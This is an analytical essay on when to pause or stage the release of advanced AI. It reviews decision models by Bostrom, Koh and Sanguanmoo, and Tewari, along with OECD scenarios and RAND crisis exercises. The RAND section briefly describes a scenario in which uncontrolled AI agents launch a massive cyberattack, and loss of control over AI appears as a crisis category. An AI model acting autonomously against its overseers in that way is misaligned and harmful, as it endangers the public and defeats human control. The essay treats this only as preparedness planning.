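|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Faster capability growth leaves less time for safety work beforehand, so the best pause is generally longer. A pause of some length is best in 44 of the 56 combinations of Bostrom's eight scenarios and seven levels of risk.

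The evidence for any particular pause length is much weaker. In 32 of those 44 cases, the best pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of safety progress drops, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. All eight scenarios use the same rates and durations for the first 1.3 years. If the burst of rapid progress lasted twice as long, many of the recommended pauses would probably get longer.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the first stage, and summarizes the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is 20 years away, the risk today is 50 percent, and safety work cuts that risk by 5 percent a year. The best plan is then to reach AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. This brings the launch forward by almost 20 years but, by the paper's schedule, raises the risk at launch from about 10 percent to 26 percent. The plan assumes that researchers would make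 the same rapid safety gains during the pause without the 20 years of preparation. Bostrom doubts that anyone can change the date of AGI much, and expects the pause to be easier to control.

Bostrom notes that a leading developer can pause only until a competitor catches up, and that current leads last a few months. This lead may be enough for the shortest recommended pauses, but a pause of 1.3 years is longer than current estimates of the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement.

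### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and reject a later one that would have helped. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes exempt from the rules. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances abruptly once the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

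The formulas leave out all of these dangers, but the last, that a pause becomes permanent, is easy to add. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 to 910 years. If the pause becomes permanent, life expectancy is 40 years, so the wait is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below about 24 percent. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the recommended eight-month wait adds only 0.8 years of life expectancy, so a chance of about 1 in 1,300 that the pause becomes permanent would cancel the benefit.

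The danger also depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement body and ends by itself. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long, and that a strictly enforced global ban is even more likely to do so.

### Counting only people now alive

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations, for measuring people's welfare instead of what they want, and for never mentioning consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before a launch. He also suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this.

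On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the calculation omits things ordinary people want, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he regards the moral view behind the calculation as one voice in a "moral parliament", a way of weighing several ethical theories together, and doesn't claim it is the correct one. He thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. He added that analysing the trade-offs doesn't settle who should decide, and that governments in practice give little weight to people in the distant future.

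That is a good defence of studying the question but a poor reason to base a launch date on the answer, because a modest concern for future people changes the answer so much. One LessWrong reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19 to 6 percent, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. None of the combinations of initial risk and safety progress still called for an immediate launch.

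The date moves so far because life expectancy changes very little over the first years of waiting. For the same reason, a tiny chance of a permanent pause can reverse the decision. In cells like this one, the date depends largely on considerations outside the model.

For humanity as a whole, the danger of waiting is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, which is presumably much lower than an individual's chance of dying. If that chance were 0.1 percent a year (an invented figure), the formula would give a wait of about 38 years instead of 9.4 for an initial risk of 50 percent, and the launch would then carry a risk of about 1 percent. Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

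People now alive would disagree about when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so a planner who gives priority to the worst off should generally launch sooner.

### The assumed life extension

Some readers called the 1,400-year lifespan arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. Under the formula, with an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, even an unlimited lifespan only shortens the wait from 9.4 to 9.1 years. This result contradicts one reader's suggestion that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case.

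A smaller gain in life expectancy matters much more. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the best wait in the same case would be 19.5 years. Bostrom tests this smaller gain in the now-or-never model but not in the timing models. Unequal access has a similar effect. If only one person in a hundred received the 1,400 years and everyone else kept 40, the average would be about 54 years, and the break-even risk for launching now would drop from 97 to 25 percent.

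Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom tests a case in which death rates fall to their post-launch level as soon as AGI becomes available. If AGI is available today and the initial risk is 50 percent, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. A LessWrong reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but that technical progress had been slow so far.

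### Safety progress as a known rate

The paper partly addresses uncertainty about safety in a version of the model that includes tests. The planner first considers seven risk levels, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another 20 percent, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the planner updates the risk estimate and decides whether to launch or keep working.

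This adaptive policy does better than the best fixed pause in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4 percent in the paper's measure of value. In one scenario, testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk at launch. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk from 20 to 17 percent. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

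But the planner in this version is unsure only about the starting risk. The planner knows in advance how fast safety work reduces that risk, and researchers can tell when they have achieved each 20 percent cut. In reality, the rate of reduction may be harder to measure than the starting risk.

Suppose a developer begins with a risk of 50 percent and pauses for 1.3 years, expecting progress of 70 and then 25 percent a year. It would expect to launch with a risk of 26 percent. If the true rates were half as high, the risk would be 38 percent. One more test would be unlikely to expose the mistake, because the system would still pass 62 percent of the time, compared with the 74 percent the developer expected.

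## Hard limits and trial deployments when learning is unpredictable

Bostrom's planner knows in advance how fast safety research reduces the danger, but a real regulator or company seldom knows what it will learn from another year of research and use. Two economic models treat this uncertainty in opposite ways. In one, a regulator puts no probabilities on what a firm will learn and looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result. That policy is a hard cap, which the regulator can set without a growth forecast. In the other, a firm puts probabilities on the pace of AI progress and maximises expected value. This often favours a trial, but the best choice changes with the forecast.

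### A regulator and a firm that learns in private

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a technology that is either safe (θ = 1) or harmful (θ = 0). Nobody knows which. A firm chooses a level *l*, which can stand for the amount of research or the extent of deployment, and which can rise but never fall. Society's payoff *v*(θ, *l*) rises with *l* if the technology is safe and falls if it is harmful. If μ is the probability that it is safe, society's expected payoff is

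*V*(μ, *l*) = μ*v*(1, *l*) + (1 − μ)*v*(0, *l*).

The firm's own payoff is an increasing convex function of *v*, so the firm is more willing than society to gamble. One example is a firm that gets all the benefits but bears only half the harm.

The regulator moves first and announces a tax φ for every level, which may depend on what the regulator learns along the way. The firm then raises the level step by step, learning as it goes, and stops when it likes. It sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more. The regulator knows neither how the firm will learn (*F*) nor exactly what it wants (*U*), and chooses the tax that solves

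max over φ of [min over *F* and *U* of E *V*(μ, *L*)],

where *L* is the level at which the firm stops and μ is its belief at that point. The main theorem gives a solution:

φ(*l*) = 0 if *l* ≤ *L*\*, and φ(*l*) = ∞ if *l* > *L*\*.

The firm pays nothing up to a limit, *L*\*, and may not go beyond it. *L*\* is where the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself, using only its own information.

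The proof starts from the possibility that the firm learns nothing extra. In that case, no tax can do better than the regulator choosing the level directly, so no policy can guarantee more than direct control does. The cap guarantees that much, and anything the firm learns in private can only improve the result. If the firm goes all the way to the cap, the result is the same as under direct control. If it stops earlier, it has learned something discouraging, and a more cautious society with the same information would want to stop too.

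Suppose a safe technology brings society 20 for each unit of *l*, while a harmful one does *l*² in harm. At even odds, the expected payoff is 10*l* − *l*²/2, which peaks at 50 when *l* = 10. A firm that bears half the harm would choose *l* = 20 without a cap. A cap at 10 guarantees society an expected payoff of at least 50, whatever the firm learns.

### How a linear tax fails

A tax of 5 per unit works just as well if the firm learns nothing, because the firm still stops at 10, but the tax fails if the firm learns a little.

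In the worst case that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe, the firm learns nothing until it reaches level 10. After that, it may discover at any step that the technology is harmful, in which case it stops. If it discovers no harm, its confidence rises just enough to make another step worth taking. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism.

With the tax, the firm in the example continues past *l* only if it thinks the technology is safe with probability at least (*l* + 5)/(*l* + 20). Society would want a probability of at least *l*/(*l* + 10). The firm's belief rises from one half exactly in line with its threshold only if a harmful technology has a 15/(*l* + 5) chance of reaching level *l* undetected. The last column below gives society's expected payoff if the technology cannot go past that row's level.

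| Level | Firm's belief that the technology is safe | Belief society would require | Chance that a harmful technology gets this far | Society's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| 20 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 60% | 38 |
| 40 | 75% | 80% | 33% | −18 |
| 100 | 87.5% | 90.9% | 14% | −254 |

The firm's belief is never more than about five percentage points below what society would require, yet the losses grow without bound. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this can happen under any policy without a hard limit if the possible harm eventually becomes far larger than the possible benefit. The firm and society need not differ much in their attitudes to risk. In one of their examples, society has a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. The worst-case payoff levels off at about −3 if the firm's coefficient is 1.6, but falls without bound if it is 1.4.

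Weak optimism plausibly describes how developers learn about rare disasters, because each month without one is slight evidence of safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued that gradual release makes AI safer because developers learn from experience. His argument may still hold, but in the model, a little learning can leave society worse off than none if it mainly encourages the developer to continue.

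### What the cap gives up

The guarantee can greatly reduce the expected payoff. Suppose the firm in the example finds out immediately whether the technology is safe, and the highest possible level is 40. With the tax, the firm stops at once if the technology is harmful and goes to 40 if it is safe, so the expected payoff is 400. With the cap, it can go only to 10, and the expected payoff is 100. If these two ways of learning are the only possibilities, the tax has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of immediate learning is above about 18 percent.

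Koh and Sanguanmoo offer two replies. If the regulator learns quickly, it can raise the cap quickly, so little is lost. If it learns slowly, a regulator with sufficiently broad uncertainty would want a hard limit even when maximising expected value, at least for technologies that can reach very high levels. The first reply is convincing. The second doesn't help a regulator that has good reason to think firms learn well, and such a regulator might reasonably prefer a higher cap or a tax. They also say that regulators can set caps too low or too high, and the theorem supports this kind of policy without specifying where to set the cap.

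### Caps that change as evidence arrives

In the adaptive version, the regulator adjusts the cap based on its own evidence, not the firm's private confidence. In the example, a regulator that expects to learn nothing more would set the cap at 10μ/(1 − μ). If its tests raise μ from one half to two thirds, the cap rises from 10 to 20. If they lower μ to one third, the cap falls to 5, but a firm already at 10 can't go back, so it stays there. A regulator that expects to learn from the next step may allow a somewhat higher level to get that information.

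Drug trials work roughly like this. A company tests a drug on progressively larger groups, and the company or the regulator can stop the trial between phases. Financial regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions have set up sandboxes, where firms try new products within limits on time, customers or deposits. Koh and Sanguanmoo warn against subsidising firms inside the limit, because a firm that earns money by continuing is slower to act on bad news. They also show that a regulator has no reason to abandon the adaptive cap halfway through. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change has a reason to manipulate them.

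In this model, learning comes only from developing the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning that comes with time, such as discovering side effects that take years to appear. An adaptive speed limit, a cap for each period that the regulator updates as evidence arrives, then gives the best guarantee.

The safe pace of release depends on how fast the regulator learns rather than on how fast the firm could go. In a two-year version of the same example, benefits and harms repeat each year and are not discounted. If nobody learns whether the technology is safe, the cap is 10 in both years. If a year of observation will reveal this, the regulator should allow only 5 in the first year, because a harmful technology released then will still do damage in the second. In the second year, the regulator lifts the cap entirely if the technology is safe and allows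 no further increase if it is harmful.

Slower scaling also gives people time to reduce the harm itself, through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the result still holds when a harmful technology can become safe over time but is less likely to do so at a large scale. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because people have since learned a great deal from scaling without significant harm.

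### Deploying, piloting or waiting

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, looks at a firm that uses AI rather than building it. The author works at an investment firm focused on AI and business software. The model belongs to the theory of real options, which values the right to decide later. There are two dates. The best AI on the market is at level *m*₀ today and will be at an unknown level *M* at the second date. A firm with know-how *k* that uses AI of level *m* earns a surplus of

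*Akm*,

where *A* is the importance of the task. Full deployment has a one-time cost *I* that the firm can't recover, and δ discounts the second date. The firm has three choices today:

- Deploy. The firm earns *Ak*₀*m*₀ now, gains know-how *d*, and captures a share ρ of later progress. The value is *Ak*₀*m*₀ − *I* + δ*A*(*k*₀ + *d*)[*m*₀ + ρ(E*M* − *m*₀)].
- Pilot. It pays a small cost *p* to gain know-how *h*, then deploys at the second date only if that is profitable. The value is −*p* + δE max(*A*(*k*₀ + *h*)*M* − *I*, 0).
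- Wait. It pays nothing, learns nothing and decides at the second date. The value is δE max(*Ak*₀*M* − *I*, 0).

A pilot is better than waiting if the know-how it produces raises the expected value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs. Deployment is better than both if ρ is high enough, meaning that the firm can swap in newer models without rebuilding everything. Waiting is best when the firm would learn too little from a pilot to justify its cost and deployment would lock it into a system that becomes outdated too quickly.

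Tewari illustrates the model with *A* = 1, *k*₀ = 0.8, *m*₀ = 1, *I* = 2, δ = 0.95, *d* = 0.2, *h* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.12. These are not estimates from real firms. Let ρ be 0.5 and the expected future level 1.8, with an 80 percent chance that *M* falls between about 1.4 and 2.3. Deployment is then worth

0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.130.

A firm that waits will find deployment profitable only if *M* exceeds 2/0.8 = 2.5, which has a 5 percent chance, so waiting is worth 0.014. After a pilot, *M* needs to exceed only 2/1.2 = 1.67, which has a 57 percent chance, so the pilot is worth 0.117. Deployment is worth slightly more than the pilot.

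When the average stays the same but the 80 percent range widens to about 1.2 to 2.7, the value of deployment stays at 0.130, because it depends only on the average. The pilot's value rises to 0.252, which makes it the best choice. The chance that the firm will deploy after the pilot falls from 57 to 40 percent, but the pilot is worth more because the firm can choose not to deploy if the outcome is bad, and the good outcomes are now much better.

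| Expected future level | Spread | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Original | −0.060 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Wait |
| 1.8 | Original | 0.130 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | Original | 0.415 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | Wide | 0.130 | 0.252 | 0.101 | Pilot |

The "original" spread keeps Tewari's volatility parameter at 0.45, and the wide spread doubles it to 0.9. Each of the three choices is best under some growth assumption. Faster expected progress makes AI more valuable but can also make committing to today's version unwise, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. Whether it does depends on ρ, the share of later progress a firm can capture. A firm that could capture 80 percent would deploy at once in the 1.8 row with the wide spread, since deployment would be worth 0.358.

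A firm that can't choose among these growth assumptions could compare regrets, as in the example with four release policies. The pilot's largest regret over the four rows is 0.103, compared with 0.311 for deployment and 0.566 for waiting. So the pilot is a sensible choice across this range, even though it is best in only half the rows.

### What the models imply for a staged release

The cap requires no growth forecast. If capability rises faster than expected, the developer reaches the same cap sooner. The regulator still has to know how much harm each level could do, how likely the technology is to be safe, and how its own evidence will develop. It must also measure the level in a way that tracks the danger. A cap on raw training compute, for example, would loosen as algorithms improved. The regulator also has to check often enough to stop the developer in time, a problem companies also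 have with their capability thresholds.

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow *l* to stand for deployment, so their theorem covers a government limit on how widely a lab may release a model. Applying it inside a lab, with the board as regulator and the product team as firm, is an extension. Each stage of a release would then have a fixed limit on access, and the next stage would open only on evidence the board had seen for itself, not on the product team's growing confidence after a quiet month. The assumption that *l* can never fall suits downloadable weights better than hosted access.

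Applying Tewari's model to a lab is a bigger stretch. Public release would count as deployment, a limited pre-release as a pilot and withholding as waiting. The firm in the model takes *M* as given, but a lab helps determine *M*, and its release may speed up rivals. The model also leaves out harm to other people. It caps the loss from a pilot at *p*, which is reasonable for a trial on the lab's own servers but not if someone steals the AI model. Competition appears only as a cost of delay. In the wide-spread case, piloting is no longer the best choice if the cost of losing ground to rivals exceeds 0.122.

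With those reservations, the model gives a useful test of a staged release: whether its lessons will still apply to the next AI model. Software flaws that defenders patch during a pre-release stay patched whichever model comes next, but a list of prompts that get past one model's filters may be obsolete in months. Tewari also advises deciding in advance, as in an adaptive policy, which observation would turn a pilot into full deployment and which would end it.

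The two models can work together, with a cap to limit the harm a trial could do and an expected-value calculation to decide whether the trial is worth running. Their implications differ as uncertainty grows. For Tewari's firm, a wider spread makes a trial more attractive because the firm can lose only *p*. A regulator facing possible irreversible harm has no such limit on its losses unless it imposes one.

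*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI labs' own releases, so it applies more directly to release decisions, though it deals with reputation and profit rather than safety. A lab chooses between cheap, reversible patches and rare, costly changes of direction, and controls how often it publishes test results. The model predicts that labs publish less just before a major release. If that is right, a developer that uses a rival's published results as a signpost may have fewer of them just when it most needs them.

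## Written scenarios and crisis exercises, and the evidence that they help

Written scenarios and crisis exercises are better suited to many practical questions that economic models of caps and trials leave out, such as who would notice a dangerous change and who has the authority to respond. They are good at exposing gaps in a plan, but there is little evidence that they lead to better decisions. AI progress also overtook one of the main sets of scenarios within months.

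### The OECD's four paths to 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It draws on published research, interviews with nine experts in computer science and robotics, and test results up to October 2025. It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. The experts expected progress by 2030 to fall between the slowing and continuing scenarios, but all considered a much wider range plausible.

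The scenarios differ in how quickly AI's time horizon doubles. For software work, Hobbs and colleagues start with a doubling time of seven months and a time horizon of 137 minutes, meaning that AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person that long.

| Scenario | Assumption about doubling | Length of software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Task length doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
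| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Each doubling takes seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

These are 24-hour days, so a 24-day task is 576 hours of work, or more than 14 weeks at 40 hours a week. The written scenario describes such tasks as taking a person roughly a month, which makes continued progress sound less dramatic than the calculation implies.

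Hobbs and colleagues call the last scenario's 10 percent cut in each successive doubling time relatively arbitrary, and they try other values. If each doubling takes 30 percent less time than the last, AI reaches the same level in 2027 instead of 2030. At 3 percent it does so in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. With the 10 percent cut, the formula also breaks down soon after 2030, because the doubling times of 7 months, 6.3, 5.67 and so on add up to 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months, after which the task length would be infinite.

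Progress has already been faster than in any of the four scenarios. METR's estimate of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 is noisy, but even the accelerating scenario reaches only about 5 hours by that date. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a plateau that begins in 2027. Still, anyone using the scenarios now should restart them from today's capabilities and add a faster one.

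### What the four paths imply for a release

Hobbs and colleagues ask policymakers to consider the full range of scenarios. They leave the choice of policy to others and draw no conclusions about when a developer should release a model.

A planner can use the doubling times to help estimate how long a rival would need to match the leader's current model. Forty-three months after the OECD's starting point, the next doubling would take 20 months if progress slows, 7 if it continues and less than 3 if it accelerates. A rival whose best model handles tasks half as long, and who improves at the leader's pace, would need about that long to catch up. The worked example assumes that defenders need six months to patch the flaws the model can find.

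If progress slows, the developer can hold the model for the full six months with time to spare. If progress continues, six months is barely enough, so the developer needs a policy it can adapt when a rival gets close. If progress accelerates, defenders will have finished less than half their work when the rival catches up. The developer would then have to help them patch faster or give them its next model early. It would also have to pay more attention to internal use, because AI's contribution to AI research is one cause of the acceleration.

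If capability growth stalls, the leading developer still loses its lead, because rivals can keep improving until they reach the same ceiling. But with no stronger model on the way, the developer can take a staged release slowly, and what it learns in the early stages will still apply in the later ones.

All of this depends on how far behind the rival is, which the scenarios don't specify because they describe only the most advanced systems in the world.

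Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants in which some abilities improve faster than others. In one variant of the stall, AI gets better at coding and mathematics while most other abilities do not improve. A general index would then be a poor guide to when a release is safe.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, has five scenarios that also differ in security, international cooperation and how widely people share the benefits. In one of them, competition makes safety a lower priority. This is useful for release decisions because a developer's best policy depends on whether rivals would also wait. However, the government presents further capability gains as a finding that holds across its scenarios, so they are less useful for testing a plan against a complete stall.

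### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises start with a crisis and explore what people would do next. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) justifies this approach by arguing that the effects of AGI are so uncertain that the US government will probably make policy in response to incidents rather than mainly through laws passed in advance. The government can still prepare for those incidents.

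An exercise lasts two hours, and its 10 to 16 participants don't need to prepare. In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They hear about an emergency, question an expert and recommend a response. Then the situation changes and they advise the president again. RAND's notetakers record what the players needed to know, which capabilities they wished they had and which plans someone should have written beforehand.

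In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, the United States suffers a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. Players preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, a response plan prepared before the attack and a way to analyse AI models quickly. Many pointed out that most people with the skills to do that analysis work for AI companies.

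The Two Moonshots scenario bears more directly on the pace of progress. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise. In the scenario, China begins a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company announces that it has built AGI and asks the government for support. Players first had to decide whether to believe these claims. Their advice then depended on how much time they thought they had and whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

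*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest of the three series, in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts took part in ten exercises. Participants faced a biological emergency in which AI had played a part. One of their main disagreements was whether to restrict AI models or to focus on particular people and groups who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better early warning.

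The players were advising a president, but some of the lessons also apply to companies. An adaptive release policy might require a developer to act when a rival matches its model. Someone then has to check the rival's claim, and the company has to decide beforehand whose judgement it will accept. An exercise can also uncover ordinary practical problems. A two-hour exercise on sudden export controls, for example, might have shown Anthropic before it launched Claude Fable 5 that it had no quick way to check users' nationality.

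The exercises are weaker evidence about which policies work. They record what players wanted after a short discussion, and a capability that ten groups ask for could still be a poor use of money. Each series also uses a fixed story. The players in Two Moonshots disagreed about how much time they had, but RAND didn't run the same crisis at several speeds of AI progress to see when the players' advice changed. Doing so would take fairly little extra work, since the exercises are short and RAND already repeats each one with different people.

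### From scenarios to measures

Once planners have a set of scenarios, they still have to decide what to buy or build. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for doing this, adapted from defence and emergency planning. Planners identify what a government would need to be able to do in each crisis, rather than which crisis is most likely.

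They consider four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, misuse of AI in biology, and misuse of AI in cyberattacks. To avoid choosing stories that suit their own expectations, they pick three yes-or-no questions for each kind and look for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether AI acts without human approval.

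The full design has 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities. For each pair, a rater decides whether the capability would be relevant, whether the government could deploy it without special preparation and whether anything else could replace it. The rater then scores how much it would help and how much harm it might do to others. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. One rule selects capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring. Another works like insurance and selects only those that would be irreplaceable in the worst scenarios.

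In a pilot with 13 of the 65 capabilities, most ranking rules gave similar results. Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries came near the top under nearly all of them. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, getting institutions to act together qualified in about one of the 28 scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in about nine. This counts in favour of hosted access over downloadable weights.

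If the rankings are this stable, a government could start work before agreeing on how likely each crisis is, but the pilot isn't strong enough to establish that they are. The team did the rating itself, nobody rated a capability more than twice, and Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative. They also acknowledge that because every scenario has the same weight, the result depends on which scenarios are included. And because every scenario is a crisis, the count doesn't show what a measure would cost if no crisis came.

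The method barely tests different rates of capability growth. Only the loss-of-control scenarios vary whether AI has begun to improve itself, and only as a yes-or-no condition.

A developer could use the same two ideas with growth rates in place of crises. In the worked example with four release policies, suppose the lab pays for extra engineers so that defenders can patch the flaws in four months instead of six. The loss from the 3-month hold falls from 15 to 7 at the three slower growth rates and from 32.25 to 18.25 at the fastest. If the engineers cost less than 8 on the same scale, the lab is better off at every growth rate, which changing the length of the hold can't achieve.

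Insurance requires a probability estimate, though a rough one may be enough. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, but only if rivals grow at the fastest rate. It is worth buying if the probability of that rate is above 5 percent. Two people who put that probability at 10 percent and 40 percent can agree to buy the safeguard without resolving their disagreement.

Both lists need revising as AI changes. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing the scenarios at signposts agreed in advance, but they don't specify the signposts. An obvious one, given the OECD scenarios, would be a measured capability above the fastest path in the set. Sarma and colleagues add that if AI could transform the economy in the late 2020s, a yearly review would be too slow. They recommend tracking several imperfect indicators as they change, including how much AI researchers rely on AI in their work.

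### Running thousands of futures on a computer

In a 2026 project proposal on LessWrong, a writer argues that AI governance has too many interacting uncertainties for any hand-written set of scenarios to cover. A blockade of Taiwan, for example, could play out differently depending on whether the chip factories survive, what the United States has stockpiled and how the Dutch government treats exports of chipmaking machines. Five such questions with four possible answers each give 1,024 combinations.

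The proposed remedy is computational exploratory modelling, which here means a computer model that generates tens of thousands of futures and combines Robust Decision Making (RDM) with signposts. The founder of such a project could publish the model as free software or start a consultancy to adapt it for each client.

The writer also sees risks. If many think tanks planned with versions of one model, they could all miss the same danger, whereas today their mistakes are at least partly independent. AI companies could use a public model to predict what their critics will do. The think tanks might also be too busy to use such a model.

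When the proposal appeared, its writer knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. That would be too strong a claim about computer models of AI policy in general, since *The Oracle's Gambit* and the AI Futures Project both used them to test policies. Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles of RDM, but with human ratings instead of a simulation.

The claim still seems right about the complete method, since no published study of an AI release appears to have gone through the whole RDM cycle. A large developer has the staff and computing power to do it, as well as private data on its own rate of progress that outside analysts lack.

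### Do these methods improve decisions?

Experiments give some evidence that scenarios help. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under uncertainty. Some used a tool that presented scenarios, and others used one that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

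Supporters of RDM hope for this effect, though Lempert helped to develop the method. The experiment also shows only that people's choices changed, not that the new choices turned out better. Someone who already worries too much about the worst case might make worse decisions after studying it more closely.

Scenarios can also distort people's sense of what is likely. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that after experts had worked through detailed scenarios of a country's future, many assigned probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes that added up to more than 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this error. A release committee that needs probabilities should therefore write them down before discussing scenarios, and check afterwards that they still add up.

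Outside the laboratory, RDM clearly affected a decision at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which revised its water plan after RAND's tests. But RAND measured the improvement in the same model it had used to revise the plan. Showing that customers were better off would require comparing the agency's later costs and shortages with what the old plan would have produced. There is no public record of RDM influencing an AI release decision.

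Badly chosen scenarios can do lasting harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards those threats. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and still shaped the list long after the dangers had changed. In Britain, an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners were right to expect a pandemic, but they prepared too narrowly for influenza, and their plans failed against COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

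Some planning rules exclude the most uncomfortable futures. Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000. A new danger from AI could fail either test simply because nobody can estimate its likelihood well. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning around "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". They argue that preparing for a harder scenario often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is true of faster patching in the release example, but not of every precaution. A developer that always prepared for the fastest growth would sometimes release a model too early because it expected rivals that did not appear.

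Good scenarios may also fail to reach the people who decide. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have long made too little use of forecasts, partly because a forecast seldom shows what difference their own choice would make. An executive told that a rival has a 20 percent chance of catching up by March still can't tell whether to delay a launch. It would be more useful to know how a three-month delay would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues add that planners rarely take forecasts into account unless senior people insist.

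Exercises address this problem more directly because the people who would have to decide can take part. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. But governments change, and the officials in office during a real crisis may never have taken part in one. This is easier for an AI developer, because the few executives who approve its releases could all do a two-hour exercise together before each one.
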